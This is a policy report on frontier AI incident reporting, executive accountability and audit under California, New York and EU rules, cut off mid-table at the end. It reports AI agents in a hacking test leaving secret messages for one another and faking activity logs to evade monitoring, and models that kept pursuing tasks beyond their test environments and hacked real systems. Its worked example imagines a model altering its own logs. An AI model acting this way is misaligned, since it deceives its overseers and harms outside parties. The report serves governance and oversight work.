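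The next step is triage, which is deciding how serious an event might be and who needs to know. An on-call incident lead from outside the testing team should be responsible for it, with authority to stop tests and wake people up. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, recorded that OpenAI had response leads, on-call rotations and thresholds for escalating a problem, but found no information on a comparable framework at Google DeepMind. Even with these arrangements, OpenAI was slow to understand the unauthorised traffic between May and July 2026. An on-call rota helps only if staff call the person on duty when they see something they cannot explain.

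Triage can also go wrong by settling on a cause too early. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as intended. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing their tasks and that they had acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. An incident lead does better to record what happened and leave the cause open, because an incident given a label such as "misconfiguration" may not reach the people who decide whether to report it.

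### Deciding whether an event is reportable

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
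4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of these four grounds require harm to have occurred already. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill's definition had narrowed to actual harm. A model breaking into a company's systems and copying its data is covered only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic or the fourth ground applies.

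This explains why the summer's incidents produced no mandatory state reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Brandon Pho of Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Anthropic and Meta incidents also fell outside SB 53. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

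Snow's conclusion about OpenAI is debatable. According to METR's investigation, as Pho describes it, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exercise tested hacking, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" false logs. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. The office could still argue that it did not, but roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic's cases are easier because the company found no attempt to conceal evidence.

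The EU defines a serious incident more broadly. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident but not of the one involving RubyGems. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers models still being tested, because the AI Act's preamble says that providers' duties apply once a model is on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model is exempt, while the AI Office could reply that it is a version of one already on the market.

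A lawyer and a senior safety researcher should decide together whether to report to the regulator. The lawyer may not see that altered logs are significant, and the researcher may not know that the statute covers them. They should decide within a limit of perhaps 24 hours and write down their reasons, especially if they decide against reporting. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the company considered the question.

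Reporting every doubtful case makes it harder for officials to find the serious ones. Carnegie's Singer and his co-authors examine how California should triage incident information, among other early implementation choices. For now, though, officials have too few reports. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed expanding incident reporting, among other changes, but the legislature has yet to act on the proposals.

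### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ in length and in the event that starts them. New York's deadlines apply from 1 January 2027. The EU column comes from the Code of Practice, which binds only its signatories; the AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay".

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
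| Starts when the developer | discovers the critical safety incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| Afterwards | May file an amended report | May file an amended report | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of that |

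SB 53 does not define "discovering". Discovery could occur when software raises an alert, when an engineer understands it, or when a lawyer concludes that the event meets the definition. These moments may be weeks apart. If discovery requires the lawyer's conclusion, a company could postpone its reporting deadline by taking longer on the legal analysis.

Summaries of the law add to the confusion by disagreeing about when the 15 days start. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, counts from discovery, whereas the California State Assembly's analysis counts from the incident. The Assembly's deadline would be impossible to meet for an event like Anthropic's fourth case, because it would have passed months before anyone knew of the event. The statute's wording supports the law firm's reading.

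New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer formally determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company can't gain time by declining to reach a conclusion. Whose knowledge counts remains unclear. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so a night-shift engineer's discovery may start the 72 hours even if no manager hears of it until Monday. The EU code's trigger, the company's knowledge that its model was involved, depends even less on a legal conclusion, because a company can know this long before it knows how the law classifies the event.

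A developer subject to all three needs its own written rule for when deadlines start. It could count every deadline from the moment the incident lead confirms that a model has acted on a real outside system, or that someone has been harmed. Reports would sometimes be due earlier than the law requires, and more of them would be incomplete. That seems acceptable, since both states allow amendments and a missed deadline is harder to fix. If Anthropic's July findings had met New York's definition and the law had been in force, a report would have been due on 27 July, when the company was only just contacting the victims.

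### Drafting, sign-off and filing

Reports to the states are short. SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York calls for the same items. The EU code calls for more, including the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and eventually an analysis of the cause.

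The incident lead, who knows the facts, should write the first draft of the report to the regulator. Lawyers then check it, and their edits often obscure what happened, as when "the model attacked a company" becomes "the model interacted with an external environment". The lead should see the final version and be able to record an objection. A draft can also claim more than staff know. Saying that staff have found no evidence of stolen data in the logs examined so far is safer than saying that no data was stolen.

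One named executive should sign each report, with a deputy to cover nights and holidays. If five departments must approve a report, any of them can delay it by not responding. A sensible default is for the incident lead to file a preliminary report if the executive has not answered a few hours before the deadline. The company also needs to set up its accounts with each office in advance and make sure that someone with the password is available outside working hours.

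After a developer files an incident report, someone has to answer officials' questions and correct the report as facts emerge. This work is easy to neglect because the incident team disperses once the immediate danger has passed. The lead should keep the file open until a named person has confirmed that the fixes work. The file should hold the original logs, every draft, and a record of who made each decision and when. The EU code requires signatories to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, which is a sensible minimum elsewhere too.

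An inaccurate report can itself create liability, because both states ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. ZwillGen notes that the Californian law also bans large developers from misleading anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both states exempt statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake in a first report should be exempt if the company had checked the evidence available to it. A company would have a weaker defence if it had guessed, or if it had failed to correct a claim after its own investigators disproved it.

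Anthropic's July account shows how such a defence might work. The company said that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the post. In September it published a correction and explained why it had made the mistake. The law treats reports to the federal task force differently. No statute requires them, but knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even in a voluntary report, and individual employees can be prosecuted for it.

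### A worked example

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has signed the EU code and sells its models in New York and Europe. In March 2027 it tests the hacking ability of an updated version of a model it already sells. All times are San Francisco time.

| Time | What happens | Deadline it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 22:00 | The model leaves the test network and enters the server of a firm that supplies software to hospitals. Nobody notices. | None yet |
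| Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | A monitor flags an outside address. The engineer on duty calls the incident lead, who stops the test. | None yet, on most readings |
| Wednesday 3 March, 11:00 | The lead confirms that the server is real and calls the firm. | EU: five days, ending on Monday 8 March at 15:00, which is midnight in Brussels |
| Friday 5 March, 14:00 | Investigators find that the model altered its own logs to hide the intrusion from its monitor. | New York: Monday 8 March at 14:00. California: Saturday 20 March |
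| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | The firm says that the intrusion corrupted medication schedules now in use on hospital wards. | Both states: Sunday 7 March at 09:00 |

By Wednesday evening, the lawyer and the safety researcher must decide whether the intrusion is a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. If they think it is, they have until Monday to report it. They must also decide whether the code covers a version still being tested. The company would be wise to assume it does, because an earlier version is on sale and a short initial report takes little effort.

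Friday's decision is harder because the altered logs may meet the fourth state ground, whereas the intrusion alone met none of the four. For the fourth ground to apply, the lawyer and the researcher have to agree that the hacking test was not designed to make the model hide its actions from the developer, and that the concealment shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is already running if the facts support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred. Most of those hours fall on the weekend, so the company needs a lawyer, a researcher and an executive who are available on Saturday.

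On Saturday morning, the lead has to warn the hospitals at once, whatever the law requires, and the company has a day to inform a public authority. The statutes let the developer choose a suitable one, such as a health department or the police. If the developer has no list of contacts, it may spend much of that day finding the right official. The executive should sign the New York and EU reports by Monday morning, and the California report could go out the same day, since the facts are the same. Reporting that early would meet California's deadline even if the state counted discovery from Wednesday, which would make the report due by 18 March. The first EU update would be due by 5 April if the incident was still unresolved.

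Neither state would have required a report on these facts if the model had not altered its logs. The 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident, so even the corrupted medication schedules would not have triggered it until a patient was hurt. The EU's two-day limit might have applied if the damage to the hospitals' systems had been serious and irreversible. If the company counted from Wednesday, when it learned of its model's involvement, that limit would have expired before anybody knew of the damage. A company in that position should report at once and explain the dates.

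### Staff reports as a second route

Whether information gets from detection to filing depends on managers being willing to pass it on. SB 53 gives some employees another way to report concerns. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent them from doing so.

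If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A successful employee can recover legal fees. The law, in the copy of the bill hosted by Sidley, also exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain one through a records request.

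Large developers must also keep an internal channel through which these employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person every month on the investigation and its response, and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. To send the monthly updates, the company needs a messaging system that lets both sides write to each other without revealing the employee's name. An outside provider should probably run it, since employees may doubt that a channel on the company's own network is anonymous. Even then, the content of a report may identify its author, for example if it concerns a test that only three people worked on.

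SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only some workers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies, and according to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill no longer covered contractors. SB 53 would not have protected an employee of Irregular who noticed the open internet connection and told the attorney general, or a salesperson at Anthropic who heard about it from a customer and did the same. California's general whistleblower law fills only part of this gap, because it protects all employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, but many dangerous events at an AI developer break no law.

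New York's RAISE Act has no section on staff reports, so employees rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who disclose what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers more people than SB 53 does. But employees must usually try to notify the employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger, and the law doesn't require an AI developer to run an anonymous channel or send monthly updates.

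An employee in New York could also report a critical safety incident through the mechanism that state law provides for the public. The new office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. An insider's warning could be overlooked among complaints about chatbots unless the office finds a way to identify reports from developers' employees.

In Europe, staff can go straight to the regulator. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool that lets people with a professional connection to a model provider report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials through an encrypted mailbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and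 once a person shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify what it did. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco can use the tool but may have to rely on American law if her employer dismisses her.

### When the accused is an executive

An ordinary internal channel is least useful when the complaint is about someone who controls it. Suppose an employee alleges that the chief executive told staff to stop investigating suspicious traffic until after a product launch. If the complaint goes to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive, the general counsel would have to investigate the person their career depends on. The chief executive might also sign the incident reports.

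SB 53 requires the company to share employees' reports and its responses with officers and directors each quarter. The company has no such duty toward an officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing. But the law does not expressly forbid the company to show the accused a complaint, and it sets no rule on who investigates. The exception also does not cover a head of research who is not formally an officer.

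A developer can fill these gaps in advance by having the channel's outside provider send any complaint about a senior executive directly to an independent director. That director would hire a law firm that does no other work for the company and have the relevant messages preserved before the accused learns of the complaint. The accused would have no part in the investigation, in decisions about the complainant's job or in signing any related incident report. Removing the accused from all safety decisions at this stage would go too far, because a rival could then sideline an executive with an anonymous message. If the complaint also implicates the independent directors, the employee can still go to an outside authority.

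The OpenAI case shows why a regulator needs information from staff even when outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, had access to an 18-day window from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told the site that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. The outside researchers could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but employees were most likely to know whether a manager had ignored the warnings in May.

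Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It permits employees to share confidential information and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. This makes it easier for staff to speak, but unlike the Californian protections and the EU tool, it depends on the company's consent.

### One reporting office or several

A developer with customers in several jurisdictions can handle all incident reporting from one central office or assign a team to each. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the act as another unique state standard. Illinois has its own reporting duty, and the White House task force also wants immediate disclosure.

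The main argument for a central office is consistency. If the Brussels team reports that a model deceived its monitor and the Sacramento team calls the same event a network fault, officials who compare the reports will ask which is true, and one of them may amount to a misleading statement. A central office can also spot patterns across incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that could not load a practice copy of a visa form, so it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The incident might look trivial alone, but beside the hacking cases it looks like another instance of a model continuing a task after leaving its test environment.

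Separate teams know the local law and the officials who apply it, and they can catch each other's mistakes. If a central lawyer wrongly decides that an event isn't an incident, the company may not report it anywhere. A lawyer in Brussels, working from the broader European definition, might have asked for the logs. Time zones also matter, because a European deadline can expire in the middle of the afternoon in California, as the worked example shows.

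The better arrangement is probably a central office that keeps one factual record and tracks every deadline, with a lawyer for each jurisdiction who decides whether that jurisdiction's definition applies. Every report would then draw on the same facts. The lawyers should be able to file without the central office's permission if a deadline is close, so that a mistake by that office does not block every report. A developer just above the revenue threshold may keep an outside firm on call for this legal work.

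State offices could reduce the duplication. In both California and New York, a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state office has designated as equivalent or stricter. The developer must then send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time it files it. Because guidance documents qualify, a state would not have to wait for Congress to act. In October three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. A state could designate such a document only if its reporting standards were at least as strict as the state's own, which in New York would mean a reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

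## Responsible executives and internal controls

Officials receive an incident report only after something has gone wrong. A developer's frontier AI framework can help prevent incidents, but only if particular people act on it. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. To turn this promise into an internal control, the company needs a stated risk threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, an owner who must act on the result, a record of what the owner did, and an escalation rule for decisions the owner should not make alone. The controls in the first layer of the White House accord need the same five parts.

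### Setting a threshold

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses a key risk indicator to estimate the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator to estimate the protection, such as the share of misuse attempts that the safeguards block. The company sets a threshold for each indicator. If a model scores above the risk threshold, its safeguards must score above the control threshold.

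Any two of a company's risk tolerance, its model's capability and its safeguards determine the third. Suppose the company will accept a 0.1% chance per year of a certain attack, and it estimates that a model with no safeguards would raise the chance to 2%. The safeguards must remove 95% of the risk. If the best available remove only 80%, the remaining chance is 0.4%, four times the tolerance, and the company has to improve the safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back.

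The 2% is very hard to estimate. American aviation regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they have long accident records to compare with that figure. An AI developer has no such record for biological attacks, so it must rely on expert judgement informed by tests. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the tolerance. For now, developers set it implicitly when they decide which safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can't easily tell how much risk the developers have accepted.

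### A commitment on biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to maintain or improve a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers (software that screens users' requests and the model's answers), access controls, security measures, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards.

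The threshold covers models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It defines these people much more clearly than it defines how much help is significant.

Anthropic's own experts run the tests and draft the risk assessment. The company's policy sets no pass mark, because the company believes it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That belief may be sincere, but without a pass mark the team can wait until it sees the results to decide what counts as passing. A supervisor could ask for the pass mark the team used and for proof that the team set it before testing.

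The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, is responsible for carrying out the policy. This officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The policy's governance rules do not cover disagreements between the two.

Anthropic records its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months with some redactions. The report also covers noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous one. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so many people could notice if it left out something important.

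Under the escalation rule, the officer and the chief executive send an approved report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Normally the board and the trust learn of the decision after it has been made. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. Requiring a second approval in that case is sensible because a company has an interest in accepting that argument.

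Anthropic's history shows how such controls fail in practice. Its public log of changes to the policy includes a 2024 review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. The delay was easy to catch because the policy set a date. The weak tests were more serious, because a model can appear to be below a threshold when nobody has tried hard enough to find out what it can do. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk, and it doubled the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It may have been right on both points, but it was relaxing a deadline it had missed.

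### Responsibility under the EU code

California and New York let developers decide who does what. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Its signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. They must also define, assign and document responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The code names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient.

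| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, with parts delegated to operational managers |
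| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Giving the board evidence that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A signatory may choose a different arrangement that suits its structure, but under any arrangement the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety testers need the same chips as the researchers training the next model. A risk officer who has to ask the head of research for those chips is not very independent.

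Separating the people who own risks from those who monitor them is the most demanding part of the arrangement. The head of research is answerable for the risks that research creates, so that nobody can treat safety as another department's problem. A colleague of similar rank, whose job does not depend on finishing the model, must monitor those risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of what the company gives the AI Office, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. The framework lists several senior posts, including the head of preparedness and the chief compliance officer, but only as people who may propose changes to the document. It refers readers to an appendix of the company's voluntary policy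 for detail on who decides about deployment. It is hard to tell from the public version which executive is responsible for a given risk, or how directors in Dublin would resist a decision already made in San Francisco, though the confidential version may be clearer.

### The first two lines in a laboratory

The three lines model separates the teams whose work creates risks from the people who challenge those teams. This separation is usually clear in a bank, where traders and risk officers have distinct jobs, but it is harder to draw in an AI laboratory because the few people who understand a dangerous capability well enough to test for it have often built the safeguards against it.

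Suppose a team of safety researchers builds a classifier that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens and then designs the attacks used to test it. The researchers will tend to try attacks they have already thought of, which are the ones the classifier stops, so they can honestly report that it works better than it does. For this control they belong to the first line, even though they are safety researchers.

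People in the second line decide how demanding the test must be, repeat part of it, and can report a disagreement to someone above both teams. They should also set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. A laboratory with few experts can have the same people build some safeguards and judge others, as long as nobody judges their own work. For example, a researcher who builds safeguards against hacking could judge the biological ones, and vice versa.

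Existing roles do not fit clearly into either line. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first line or the second, and the current policy does not settle the question. The officer approves decisions on models, oversees the resources for safety work, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer may therefore have to judge a decision that he or she approved. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

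OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a second line. It reviews test results and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, but Stelling and colleagues note that the leaders can decide without it. An advisory group can still be useful if leaders have to record and explain each decision to bypass it.

Companies are also building more conventional compliance departments. A job advertisement from Anthropic describes a team responsible for the company's compliance frameworks, policies, controls testing and reporting. These staff can confirm that a test took place on time and that the right person signed the result. They probably cannot judge whether a virology test was hard enough, so the second line, which oversees risk and compliance, needs technical experts too.

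A newer problem is that AI does some of the checking. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. If the first line uses a model to write its assessment and the second line uses the same model to review it, both may miss the same things. The second line needs to use a different model or, for the most important findings, have people read the raw results.

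### Compliance documents beside voluntary policies

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Anthropic says it uses this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division on 28 May. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and its new Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

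The legal documents can cover risks that the voluntary ones omit. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, all of which the company removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The voluntary policy goes further in other ways, by having the company explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks and by providing for outside review of some Risk Reports.

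OpenAI's documents differ in the harms they cover and the responses they set out. The Governance Framework, a legal document, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, in line with Californian law. The voluntary Preparedness Framework, in the 2025 version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, sets a much higher threshold for severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory. The Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development at its most dangerous level of capability, while the explicit consequence of unacceptable risk in the Governance Framework is that OpenAI does not deploy the model.

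A company that keeps two documents can follow the statute's definitions in one and its own view of the risks in the other. It can also set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one.

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, which is a drawback for everyone else. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version dropped this commitment because Anthropic believes that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund were at first rather critical of the change, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They also point out that the old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar protections.

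Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. Anthropic made the February change openly and explained it at length. But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework the law requires, so it does little to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

Having two documents with different thresholds can also cause problems inside the company. Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a model might contribute to an attack killing 60 people. The company has told California that it manages risks of this size, but an employee who works from the Preparedness Framework might conclude that it falls far below severe harm. If the company then does nothing, the two documents together become evidence against it. State bans on misleading statements also apply to voluntary policies.

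A developer can avoid most of this confusion by keeping a single internal list of controls that names each control's owner and the documents it serves. Where the documents differ, staff would follow the stricter one. A supervisor would learn more from this list than from either published document.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the framework meets it to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more then reviewed all the results.

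The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. Anthropic scored highest on governance, at 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38%, OpenAI at 35%, Microsoft at 25%, Nvidia at 23% and Amazon at 21%. Naver scored 18%, xAI 16%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind 12%, Magic 10% and Cohere 7%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the missing practices were already in use somewhere in the industry.

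Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on the procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks were much weaker on who would challenge that decision, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only G42 had a formal risk committee of managers, and no company had an established central function coordinating its risk management.

These scores measure documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document suggests. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results. A company can also score well for having a threshold that is far too high. The benchmark comes from the paper by Campos and colleagues, also from SaferAI, so a sound system built on other principles might score badly. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also helped G42 write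 its framework. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, while another project, AI Lab Watch, put it far behind.

The scores are also out of date. They cover Anthropic's voluntary policy from May 2025, not its compliance framework or the 2026 rewrite, and they predate OpenAI's Governance Framework. A newer assessment, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. The index uses different criteria, so it cannot show how much any company's governance score would have risen.

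### Personal responsibility for executives

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, tries to settle by law which executive is responsible when a firm breaks a rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the regime, regulators must approve the people in a bank's most senior jobs. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the executive in charge of that area, but only if they prove that the executive failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

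In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier running the system. Anthropic's incidents raise a comparable question about who should have confirmed that an outside firm's test environment was cut off from the internet, which nobody did beforehand.

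Naming a responsible executive gives the supervisor someone to question and makes it harder for the company to blame a committee. It can also strengthen that executive inside the company. A safety officer who is personally answerable for a test has a good reason to refuse to sign off when the product team wants to skip it, and colleagues will understand why.

An officer who is blamed for decisions they had no authority over is a scapegoat, so if the chief executive can overrule the safety officer, the chief executive should answer for the result. Personal liability may also make executives more interested in protecting themselves than in finding problems. They may commission reassuring reports, avoid writing down doubts, or talk to supervisors only through lawyers, which would damage the candour that supervision relies on. Some of the few people qualified for the job might also decline it.

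The British model also depends on conditions that AI supervision lacks. Bank regulators can refuse to approve an executive, but the offices in California and New York have no such power, and the penalties in their frontier AI laws apply to companies. Bankers can compare their conduct with decades of rules and past cases, but nobody has established what steps are reasonable when testing whether a model will deceive its developer. An AI executive could therefore follow current best practice and still look negligent a year later.

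The British regime divides responsibility among several executives, and a developer could do the same without waiting for a new law. The head of research could answer for models used internally, the head of security for protecting the weights, a risk officer for the quality of the tests, and the chief executive for any decision to overrule the others. The company would publish this division in its frontier AI framework, which would make it enforceable against the company. Fines for individuals who misjudge a technical risk should probably wait until there is a clearer standard of reasonable care. There is less reason to delay fines for dishonesty, such as hiding a test result or knowingly signing a false report.

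## Internal audit and outside auditors

A developer that puts a named executive in charge of every control still needs someone else to collect evidence on whether the controls work, because the executive has an obvious reason to believe that they do. Banks and listed companies have both internal and external auditors for this, but AI developers have mostly used outsiders to answer narrow technical questions, such as how well a model can hack. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance as a whole, or whether it follows its own safety framework.

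### What an audit can test

An auditor can examine a model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Suppose a developer has promised to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. To audit the model, specialists would try to get dangerous answers out of it and past its classifiers. To audit the systems, they would check whether the company logs suspicious requests, whether anyone responds to the alerts, and whether an employee could copy the weights of an unreleased model. A governance audit would cover who approved the model's release, what that person had read, and whether anyone could have objected.

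Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and can delay a release. Gomez and colleagues also expect the findings of these audits to go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing new methods. Audits of systems draw on established IT security practices, so they cost less and their findings last longer. They can show that a company would notice a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits, which rely on interviews and documents, are the cheapest, but a company with good paperwork can pass one while its technical controls fail. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents when hackers breached it in 2017 through a known weakness it had not patched.

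Anthropic's test incidents of 2026 involved a test network with a live internet connection. A systems auditor would have discovered the connection within minutes by trying to open an outside website from the network. The tests themselves measured how well Claude could hack, and a governance audit might have found a sensible policy on test environments and missed the connection.

An evaluator tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network unaided, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company kept its written promises. The auditor checks whether staff ran the right tests on the right version of the model by the date they had set, and whether the people who could stop the release saw the results. A company can break its framework with a model that poses little risk, as Anthropic did when its staff finished a round of tests three days late, or follow a weak framework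 fully and still release something dangerous. METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its work for 2026. These were evaluations, so a good result would not have shown that either company was keeping its promises.

### Designing an internal audit team

Gomez and colleagues set out four questions that a developer has to answer when it creates an internal audit team.

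| Question | Options | What the paper favours |
|---|---|---|
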